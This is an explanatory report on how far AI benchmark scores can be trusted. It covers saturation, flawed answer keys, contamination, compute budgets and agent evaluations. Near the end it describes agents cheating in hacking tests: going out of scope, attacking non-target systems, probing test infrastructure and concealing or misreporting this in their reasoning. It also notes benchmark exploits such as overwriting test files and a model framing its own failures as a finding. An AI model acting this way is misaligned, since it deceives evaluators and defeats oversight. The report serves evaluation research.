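Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by comparing the best score on a benchmark with the fifth best. They divide the gap by its standard error, roughly how much it could vary by chance, to get R. Their index is exp(−R²), which is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with its standard error and close to 0 when it is large. They count a benchmark as saturated if its index is at least 0.7. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level and 14 reached 0.9.

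Suppose the best model scores 97% on GSM8K's 1,319 test items and the fifth best scores 95%. The index is then 0.83, so the benchmark counts as saturated. Akhtar and colleagues calculate the index with the square root of the number of items, about 36 here, so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. With the full 1,319, the same two scores give an index of about 0.001, and the benchmark would not count as saturated.

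Their own check supports the same conclusion. When they used the full number of items, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The finding that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is therefore more reliable than the figure of 29 out of 60.

The study also casts doubt on some popular remedies for saturation. Benchmarks with secret test items were no less saturated than public ones, although only four had secret items. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated, but they were also newer. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of a comparable age. So were benchmarks with more items, partly because the formula for saturation uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added.

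The research group Epoch AI built FrontierMath to stay well ahead of the models, using hundreds of original problems from most branches of modern mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* records a rise in FrontierMath scores from a baseline of 2.0% to 40.7% in 2025.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, and 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench. Scores from different years aren't strictly comparable, though. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

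### What replaces a saturated test

Once models could solve problems written for top experts, Epoch AI turned to problems that nobody had solved. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* collects questions that professional mathematicians have tried and failed to answer. A later benchmark draws on problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing them, picked 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026.

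AI companies had already announced solutions to several open problems, but usually without saying how many others their models had failed to solve. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) call such announcements a numerator without a denominator. They test each model on a fixed set of 68 open problems, so failures are counted too. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to 72 hours and $300 of computing, and must write its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

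According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. The run cost roughly $20,000, more than half of what HELM paid in fees to test all its commercial models. Further attempts by Epoch AI with larger budgets brought Astra's total to five problems and the cost of all attempts to over $220,000.

Besides money, a Lean benchmark needs people to select the problems and make sure that each Lean statement matches the original question. Lean also makes more work for the models. An OpenAI model's proof about one Erdős problem ran to 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a known result that the Lean library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct proof and still score nothing because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

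The new test also covers less mathematics than the old one, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because Erdős's interests didn't extend to the whole field. At first, it separated the models little better than a saturated test would. One model scored 3% and four scored zero, which gives about 0.78 on Akhtar and colleagues' index. They call such poor separation stagnation when the scores are still far from the ceiling, and a new generation of models can end it.

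Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of its 68 problems as already solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. These outside solutions don't count towards any model's score, but later models may learn them in training. Epoch AI can drop such problems and compare models on the rest, but dropping all 17 would leave only 51, making it harder to tell models apart.

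### A vendor's evidence for broad coverage

Galileo, which sells evaluation tools, surveyed more than 500 people who work on AI in businesses. Wells reports in *The State of AI Evaluations in 2026* that 70.3% of teams with 90–100% "eval coverage" had excellent reliability, compared with 32.4% of teams with less than 50%. Like other companies that sell evaluation tools, Galileo has an interest in the idea that more coverage is better.

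Wells, who works in Galileo's marketing, defines coverage only as the breadth and depth of testing, without saying what a coverage percentage is a percentage of. One team could report 90% because it tests 90% of its product's features, and another because it tests for 90% of the failures it has thought of. The teams also rated their own reliability. A confident team may rate both its coverage and its reliability highly, and a team with more money or an easier product may test more and have fewer failures for reasons unrelated to testing. The survey can't distinguish these explanations from an effect of testing.

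Wells's treatment of incidents is also hard to follow. Wells reports that teams which skip tests for "low-risk" behaviour have 2.3 times as many incidents, and presents this as a reason to test more. But Wells also suggests that many teams reporting no incidents lacked the tools to notice them, and describes an imagined company whose incident count triples after it starts testing properly. If better testing can raise the count as well as lower it, the count is poor evidence for or against more testing. Wells recommends Galileo's own evaluation models as the way to reach high coverage.

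Untested features plausibly fail more often. Better evidence would come from teams that agreed on a list of behaviours in advance and had someone else record the failures. Ideally, some of those teams would be assigned at random to test more of the list.

### Why a deployer may want fewer tests

Broad coverage may be the wrong aim for an organisation with one use in mind. Suppose a clinic wants the health service's assistant only to answer factual questions in Swahili. Filling the 12 empty cells in the grid would raise coverage from 40% to 100%, but the clinic would learn almost nothing new. It would learn far more from another 300 questions in the one cell it uses, taken from questions its patients have asked. Saturation might not be a problem for the clinic either. If the questions are sound and every leading model answers nearly all of them correctly, the clinic can choose the cheapest.

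A full grid can also give false confidence. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, by more than a hundred experts, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that tests often fail to anticipate how AI performs in the real world. According to the summary in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, this can happen because results are inflated or because the test setting differs from where the system is used. Adding more tests of the same kind would fix neither problem. The article recommends balancing standard tests with tailored ones, with different tests for companies that build models and companies that deploy them.

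The argument against a narrow test is that it finds only the failures its author thought to look for. The clinic's patients may well ask the assistant to work out a dose, even if the clinic didn't intend that use, and no test covers it. The clinic can reduce the risk by blocking such requests or by adding a few tests just outside the intended use.

The developer of a general-purpose model has no such option, because it can't know who will use the model or for what. A regulator concerned with rare but severe harms is in much the same position. Both need to test broadly, but they can't test everything. Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science list as an open question what evaluators should prioritise when money, people and time are limited.

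## Whether a benchmark measures what it claims

Any count of benchmark coverage assumes that the benchmarks are labelled correctly. A set of puzzles labelled "reasoning" counts as coverage of reasoning even if models solve the puzzles by recalling similar ones. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the score, so anyone who claims that a benchmark has construct validity has to support the claim with several kinds of evidence.

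### Kinds of evidence

Psychologists developed these kinds of evidence for tests of people, and Bean and colleagues apply them to language models. A test has content validity if its items cover every important part of the construct. AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators, would lack content validity as a test of calculation, because its problems use numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model can do well on them and still fail with larger numbers.

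Convergent evidence comes from other tests of the same ability. Two programming benchmarks should rank models in roughly the same order, and if they don't, at least one probably measures something else as well. Discriminant evidence shows that a test's scores don't simply track scores for a different ability.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has separate versions for mathematics and software engineering. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version but scored 164 on the software version, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. The three-point gap is small, but the difference in rankings is some discriminant evidence, meaning evidence that the two versions measure different abilities.

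Predictive validity is how well a score predicts later performance, for example whether the model with the higher programming score goes on to write more changes that a real project accepts. Ecological validity is how closely the test resembles real conditions. In one type of benchmark in Bean and colleagues' review, agents use a mock website to carry out shopping tasks collected from real people, so the requests are more realistic than the shop. A realistic test with only a few tasks can still predict later performance badly, and an artificial test can predict it well.

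### A review of 445 benchmarks

In November 2025, Bean and colleagues published a review of how often benchmark authors supply such evidence. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model, GPT-4o mini, screened out all but 522. Twenty-nine experts then read those and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

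Of these benchmarks, 78.2% came with a definition of what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely accepted definition. Slightly more than half (53.4%) came with evidence of validity, 35.2% were compared with other benchmarks for similar abilities, and just 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

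Convenience often determined the choice of items. Readily available data was the only source for 12.3% of the benchmarks and a partial source for another 27.0%. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems:

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define what the benchmark measures | Names both the ability and the task, but doesn't separate reading comprehension from logical reasoning |
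| Measure that and nothing else | A slip in arithmetic can cost a model the point even if its reasoning is sound |
| Choose items that represent the task | Writers worked from varied prompts, but the set has no reworded versions of its questions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Its problems are new |
| Prepare for contamination | Has no secret items, and no marker text to help developers keep it out of training data |
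| Compare models with statistics | Reports several runs with standard deviations |
| Analyse the errors | Has no error analysis |
| Justify the claim to validity | Compares itself with earlier problem sets, but doesn't explain how school mathematics relates to reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a test of school mathematics. The case for its validity is weaker when people cite the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

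The review covers articles only through 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Most articles had one main reviewer. A second reviewer also read 46 of them, and agreement between the two, corrected for chance, averaged 0.524, which is equivalent to giving the same answer to a yes-or-no question about 76% of the time. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but reviewer disagreement can't easily explain such a large shortage of statistical tests. The review also records what authors wrote, and a benchmark can be valid even if its authors never argued that it was.

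### Wrong answers in the answer key

Faulty items make up about 5% of GSM8K, a low share compared with some harder tests.

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) re-examines the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Of the 202 questions without images, 98 were rejected in the audit run. The researchers attributed 86 of these rejections to the benchmark, four to the grader and eight to the model. When they removed the 86 faulty questions, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79%. They also found errors in 30 of the 50 questions in CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed matter theory, and repaired 29 of them.

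Part of the rise from 47% to 79% comes from the audit's method. The audit started from rejected questions, so nearly all the questions it removed were ones the model had been failing. A faulty question would have stayed in if the model's answer happened to match the incorrect answer key. The score would also have risen if the auditors were ever too ready to blame the benchmark.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026) tests models on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics and grades only the final answers. GPT-6 Astra got 49 right. Several of its answers were first marked wrong, but the model had found errors in the human solutions. With models this strong, a mismatch with the answer key is no longer good evidence that the model is wrong, so someone has to check each mismatch. They should also check some of the matches, because correcting only the mismatches can only raise the score.

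*TheoPhysEval* also keeps problems that agents can already solve. This makes the benchmark easier, but keeping only the questions that models fail would tend to select those with wrong answers in the key, because correct replies to them are always marked wrong.

Outside audits are becoming more systematic. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had begun reviewing the quality of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there on a batch of reviews later that month, in which one benchmark was rated "Verified", three were rated "Flawed", and four others had published too little information for a verdict.

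### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

In programming benchmarks, the answer key is usually a set of automated tests. SWE-bench, from 2023, uses problems that developers reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. Its solution has to pass tests that it can't see, including those that came with the developers' fix.

Some of these tests were unfair, so OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks in 2024, with three engineers on each. The 500 tasks they kept became SWE-bench Verified, which developers soon used as a standard measure when they released new models.

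OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February, of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to change a program that draws diagrams of code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description left out. For example, one task's tests came from a fix for three separate problems, but the description covered only one.

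The 59.4% applies only to the difficult tasks OpenAI selected, about 82 of the full 500. A model that failed those 82 and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, so most of the remaining room for improvement was in tasks that a model could hardly pass fairly. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the solutions in training. It stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

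OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro, made within the same year, and estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited the benchmark in turn. Software flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated them, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 tasks broken.

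The faults in SWE-bench Pro can make scores too low or too high. Some tests reject correct solutions, while others check so little that incomplete ones pass. Insufficient checking was the fault the engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Adding points for the broken tasks therefore wouldn't correct a published score.

OpenAI traces the problem to the original tests, which developers wrote to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and never meant to recognise every acceptable solution. OpenAI now wants experienced programmers to write new benchmarks from scratch. That will cost more than collecting tasks from public projects, and the engineers' review of SWE-bench Verified shows that expert checking doesn't catch everything.

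### Faults in agent benchmarks

Agentic benchmarks can go wrong in more ways than sets of questions because they also include tools and an environment. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) distinguish task validity from outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the scoring correctly recognises success.

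Their example of poor task validity is τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that the rules say can't be changed. An agent passes these tasks if it leaves the booking database unchanged, so one that always returns an empty reply scores 38%, more than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes that researchers later found dozens of invalid tasks in τ-bench, and that a corrected version, τ-Bench Verified, fixes them.

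Zhu and colleagues turned such lessons into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten fell short in reporting. These are some of the faults:

- In SWE-Lancer, which tests programming, an agent could overwrite the test files with a test that always passes and score 100% without doing any of the tasks.
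- KernelBench checks code for graphics processors on random inputs, but it varied only the numbers and not the shape of the data. This overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.
- OSWorld has agents use a computer, partly on live websites. Changes to those sites had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its browser section, and one agent's score there was 28 points too low as a result.

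These error figures measure different things. The SWE-Lancer figure is the score an agent could get by exploiting the flaw, and doesn't show that any published score was wrong. For KernelBench and OSWorld, Zhu and colleagues measured how the flaws affected real systems' results.

The checklist also helped to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark then in development that tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. In one kind of attack, the agent makes a database pause and gets information from the delay. The benchmark checked only that the pause command appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass even if the command never ran. The fix removed an overestimate of 32.5 percentage points.

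Several of the checks take little effort. Benchmark authors can run an agent that does nothing, write a program that solves each task to prove that it's possible, and look closely at any easy task that every agent fails. But completing the checklist doesn't prove that the tasks represent the ability the benchmark claims to measure. For example, an airline environment can be free of faults and still contain only trivial requests.

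### Contamination and blind tests

Contamination means that test items or their answers were in a model's training data. The model may then answer correctly from memory. Developers can cause this without intending to cheat, because they train on enormous amounts of public text and code, which include popular benchmarks.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that setting and the software version that might have introduced it.

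To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying the wording to draw out what they had memorized. GPT-5.2 reproduced the original fix for one task from a short hint. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash described details of a task when given only its ID number. This recall proves that the models had seen some of the material, but it doesn't show how much the exposure raised their scores. That is harder to measure because the models can't be retested without the exposure.

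One way to address contamination is to write new questions of the same type and compare the scores. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are as difficult as the originals. Models did significantly worse on a new set modelled on GSM8K, and Bean and colleagues take this as a likely sign of contamination. Another approach is to keep replacing the questions. Ulurmak and Kurban give the example of LiveBench, which draws on recent sources.

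Test authors can also keep the items secret, but outsiders can't find faults in items they never see. The audits of SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam relied on access to the items. Items are also hard to keep secret when the model runs on its developer's computers, because the evaluator has to send them there.

In July 2026, NIST began a programme meant to keep test data out of developers' hands. Under its plan (NIST, 2026), organisations contribute original datasets that nobody else can access, each with a task to perform on it. Developers submit models, and NIST tests them all in a closed environment with the same data and scoring. It will publish the results with measures of uncertainty.

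NIST's AI Technology Evaluation started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page, the tests have models analyse images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, and the evaluation period opened in August. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tests, but has set no dates for the programme's four phases. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can decline to take part. Blind data can also still have a wrong answer key, and NIST and the contributors will have to find such errors themselves.

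### Do the scores predict real work?

Epoch AI has an unusual chance to test predictive validity because it maintains a benchmark index and can also give models its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model got a workspace, a Google account and about the same background information as a new employee, and then had one attempt without help.

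In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the score is the share of a checklist that an AI's work satisfied, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye call this a failure because a manager would have rejected or returned every piece of work. In one experiment, Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying.

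*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November round with newer models. The two leaders, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were roughly tied on Epoch AI's index, but Astra averaged 65% on the real work and Fable scored 17 points higher. Someone choosing between them by the index alone would have missed that difference. None of the six models met the standard for employees.

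Hong and colleagues suggest that models can perform differently on benchmarks and at work because benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train models to do well on the benchmarks. In Epoch AI's tests, models did better at programming and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement, such as designing a useful experiment.

The 17 points are weaker evidence against the index than they seem. Two models at the top of a scale are close together, and a measure that can't separate them may still distinguish strong models from weak ones. The October round also had few tasks and only one attempt at each, so a couple of unusually good or bad results could shift an average noticeably. The tasks also aren't a fair sample of Epoch AI's work. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and leaving it out makes the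 models look less useful than they are.

Another test of professional work puts the two models in the opposite order. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, although they consider it bad at software engineering. If both tests measured general professional ability, their rankings should agree more closely, so each test probably measures its own mixture of work.

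### Putting a number on validity

Some researchers try to estimate statistically how much of a score reflects the ability behind it. Social scientists have long used latent factor models for this. "Latent" means that nobody observes the ability directly, so the method infers it from patterns across many tests. In the simplest version, with one ability, each score has three parts:

score = constant + (loading × ability) + error

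A benchmark's loading on an ability is a measure of how strongly its scores follow that ability. If both are on a standard scale, the squared loading is the share of the variance in models' scores that the ability accounts for. For example, if a mathematics benchmark has a loading of 0.9 on the ability it shares with other mathematics tests, that ability accounts for 81% of the variance in its scores. If the loading is 0.3, the ability accounts for only 9%, and the benchmark mostly measures something else.

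Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, however, so a factor that looks like an ability may only reflect model size. Computer scientists more often use scaling laws, which relate performance to a model's size and the computation used to train it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a thesis from February 2026, combines factor models and scaling laws in a "structured capabilities model".

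In one experiment, the combined model fitted a collection of benchmark scores better and more parsimoniously than a latent factor model. In another, it predicted accuracy on kinds of subtasks absent from the fitting data better than a scaling-law model did. The second result is more persuasive because a flexible model can fit old scores closely and still predict new ones badly.

Methods that infer abilities from scores depend on assumptions that the scores alone can't confirm. They usually assume that errors on different benchmarks are unrelated. If a developer has trained on several public benchmarks, its models' scores on all of them rise together, and the method may count this as ability. The same can happen if all the tests are multiple choice and some models are better at that format. Many models are also variants of one another, so a hundred of them provide less evidence than a hundred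 independent models would. And the calculation finds only a pattern in the scores, so researchers need a further argument to call that pattern "reasoning".

An argument that a benchmark measures what it claims must meet different requirements depending on what a construct is. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) distinguishes three influential accounts. On the causal account, a benchmark measures reasoning only if reasoning exists in the model and helps produce the score. The inferential account requires only evidence and assumptions that justify a particular interpretation and use of the score.

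The paper favours the nomological account, which defines an ability by its relations to other abilities. On this view, a reasoning test is valid if its scores correlate with measures of, say, knowledge and memory as the theory predicts. Psychologists have decades of data on these relations in people. Language models may combine abilities differently, so a correlation that supports a test for people may not support it for models.

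## How compute limits and cheating distort the scores of AI agents

An agent's score can be misleading even when the benchmark has sound items and a correct answer key. The score understates what the agent can do if the evaluator stops it too early, and overstates it if the agent finds a way around the task and nobody notices. Both errors are less likely with short questions like those in GSM8K, but an agent may work for hours with many tools, and its score depends heavily on how the evaluator sets up the test.

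### An elicitation experiment, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of 100 hacking challenges an agent can solve at its best. She sets aside 60 at random and uses the other 40 as development tasks, which she can run as often as she likes.

At first the agent gets a one-line prompt, a command line and a budget of one million tokens, and it solves 12 of the 40 tasks (30%). The transcripts show that it lacked a common tool for inspecting programs and often ran out of tokens halfway through a promising attempt. She then changes one thing at a time. With the tool added, the agent solves 18 tasks, and with ten million tokens it solves 22. A longer prompt makes no difference, so she drops it.

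Then she freezes the protocol by writing down the prompt, tools, budget, number of attempts and scoring rule, and changing none of them afterwards. She runs the agent on the 60 held-out tasks only after this, and it solves 30. She should report this 50%. The 55% from the development tasks is probably a little too high, because she kept the settings that happened to work there, and the original 30% would have made the agent look much weaker than it is.

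Tuning on the test items causes the opposite error. Suppose she tries 20 equally good prompts on all 100 tasks, and the agent has an even chance of solving each task. Each prompt's score will vary by luck around 50%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the best of the 20 will be about 59% on average. If she reports that score, luck has added nine points. Hints written for particular tasks would inflate the score further. Held-out tasks protect against both errors, as long as they aren't near copies of the development tasks.

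Even the 50% is only a lower bound on the agent's ability, since somebody with more time might find better settings. If she wants to compare two models, she has to put the same effort into both, because a prompt developed on one may work badly on the other.

### What a larger budget buys

Researchers have studied the compute budget more systematically than most other settings. It limits test-time compute, which is the computation a model may use during a test, usually counted in tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a study led from UK AISI, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more test-time compute than usual on five benchmarks. The models came from Anthropic and OpenAI and dated from May 2025 to March 2026. The study also used existing results from two of the institute's hacking tests, for a total of 12 models and seven benchmarks.

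On the five main benchmarks, every model used the same simple scaffold and had between 5 and 30 million tokens per run. When a run's text grew past 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary to let the agent continue. The agent could submit up to 999 answers, but a run ended if another model judged three in a row to be equivalent. In half the runs the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and in the rest it got only an acknowledgement. Each model had five runs per task under each condition. A run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, except on HealthBench, which gives partial credit.

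| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is uncertain. It rests on only 12 problems, and McFadyen and colleagues give it as 11.7 ± 11.0.

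Scores on the two programming benchmarks seem to barely improve with more compute, largely because evaluators already give agents a lot of it. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, starts from one million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on these benchmarks by ten million. SWE-bench Pro's faulty tasks may also limit the gain, since extra tokens don't help when a test rejects correct solutions.

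Feedback also affected the results. On Humanity's Last Exam, further submissions added 25.2 points when the agent was told whether it was right and 9.3 points when it wasn't told. A programmer can often get this feedback by running the code, but a person with a difficult exam question usually can't. McFadyen and colleagues therefore consider such feedback most realistic for work that a program can check.

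HealthBench, which grades replies to medical questions against criteria written by doctors, is the clearest case where a longer run didn't help. All six models stopped improving within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing to their scores. UK AISI suggests that compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, but the models had no tools on this benchmark. They may also have lacked the medical knowledge, or the grading model may not have given better answers higher scores.

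HealthBench scores rose when the models made several attempts. With the pass mark set at the median score, the pass rate was 50.1% when each model spent its whole budget on one run. It was 78.4% when each model split the same budget among ten runs and needed to pass only one. The higher figure is useful only if a person or a reliable program can pick the best reply. Models in the study often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

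Newer models generally gained more from large budgets. They solved harder tasks and did so more consistently, though not always with fewer tokens. A low limit can therefore hide some of the progress between generations. However, AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the collection.

### Why long tasks suffer most

UK AISI's researchers also compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would need. They used 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of their own hacking tasks, and took the cheapest successful run by any agent on each. The relationship is roughly a power law:

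tokens = constant × (human time)^b

The exponent b is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so an agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that takes a person twice as long. The institute's rule of thumb is thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour's task and billions for a week's work. These figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, because they rise faster than the fitted exponent allows. A task that takes a person 60 times as long should need at most 60 times the tokens.

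The tasks also vary considerably around the trend, and the comparison covers just two fields and can include only tasks that at least one agent solved. Still, the trend explains why a fixed budget limits agents most on long tasks, where they run out of tokens before finishing a full attempt. In one of the institute's tests, The Last Ones, an agent has to carry out an attack that would take an expert about 20 hours on a simulated network. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

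Compute limits distort the time horizon, one of the most widely quoted measures of AI progress. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes 80% of the time. For the leading models on UK AISI's hacking tasks, this was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, time horizons also grew about 60% more steeply with the higher limit, so any estimated rate of progress depends partly on the evaluator's token limit.

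### A curve instead of a single score

An evaluator can plot the score against compute to avoid reporting a score that depends on one arbitrary limit. The evaluator gives every run a large budget and records how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. The score at any smaller budget is the share of runs that had succeeded by that point. If four of ten runs succeed within one million tokens and two more succeed by ten million, the score is 40% at one million tokens and 60% at ten million. One set of long runs is enough to plot the whole curve, though an agent that knows it has a small budget might work differently from the start.

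If the curve is still rising at the end, the final score is a lower bound. If it has levelled off, more compute of the same kind probably won't raise the score, although a different scaffold might.

A curve can also separate speed from ability. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes runs on Terminal-Bench with up to 32 times the normal time limit. With the normal limit, OpenAI's models scored much higher in the company's own scaffold, Codex, than in another scaffold, Terminus-2. With more time, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that Codex mainly made the models faster. Transluce's analysis of two Codex models on the same benchmark also suggested that the time limit affected scores. The gap still matters to a customer who needs quick results, but it doesn't show that a model can't do the tasks in the slower scaffold.

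More compute can even lower a score. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) tested agents on estimating redshift, which astronomers use to work out how far away galaxies are. The score is R², where 1 is perfect and a negative value is worse than always guessing the average. Without extra information, a longer budget lowered the agents' score from −0.43 to −0.71, apparently because they pursued a wrong approach further. With information about the interface, a longer budget raised the score from −0.61 to −0.38. With the protocol, agents scored 0.75 at every budget.

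Evaluators still tend to report one number, partly because long runs are expensive. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study with the security company Irregular, reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. One run is affordable, but a reliable estimate needs several runs on each of many tasks. Success rates on the institute's tasks rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled, so each further point took more tokens than the last. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after using between 10 and 50 million tokens, so an evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have missed them.

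Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators under pressure from rising compute costs and short of time because of the pace of new releases. A single number is also easier to put in a league table or compare with a safety threshold.

A score at a limited budget can be the right number if the evaluator chooses the budget for a purpose and states it. A company that will spend $5 on each task needs the score at $5. For comparisons, McFadyen and colleagues recommend giving models the same budgets across a wide range, because otherwise a system can win by spending more. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, warns that two systems can make nearly the same discoveries even when one costs nine times as much as the other.

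Irregular has proposed cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, as a guide to choosing a budget. Suppose ten runs at $2 each produce one success, ten at $5 produce five, and ten at $12 produce six. The cost per success is $20, then $10, then $20 again, so the middle budget is the most economical. But the largest budget produces one more success, and for a dangerous ability that success may be the most important result. UK AISI is therefore also trying to define the smallest budget that still gives an informative result, and to forecast the results of expensive runs from cheaper ones. Such forecasts will fail if performance levels off or jumps beyond the range of budgets tested.

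### When agents cheat

An agent with a generous compute budget can still succeed by cheating. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, covers hacking tests in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated environment. The agent is supposed to hack, but only within a set scope. The institute defines cheating as going outside that scope, or breaking an explicit rule, to reach the goal by a route the task shouldn't permit. It doesn't assume that the model means to deceive anyone.

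A language model read each run's actions and reasoning and labelled any cheating. Researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and checked it against cases that people had found. Every model tried to cheat in some of its runs, though none had instructions to do so. More capable models weren't consistently more or less likely to cheat. The monitor may have missed some attempts, so UK AISI treats the rates it measured as minimums.

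Some agents searched for published solutions. Others attacked systems that weren't the target, or probed the testing software for the answer. In one case the institute had misconfigured a task, making it impossible to solve, and the agent tried so persistently to reach the testing infrastructure that it set off a security alert.

Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated is unreliable. Models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat, and they described them as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning was also unreliable evidence, because it often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7, which decides how much reasoning to write, rarely wrote any about the cheating action. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

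UK AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and knows of no successful cheating in its published scores. It admits that this assurance covers only cheating its reviewers can recognise. The review also takes time that evaluators often lack before a release, and it may become less effective as models get better at concealing what they do.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 11 hours or 270

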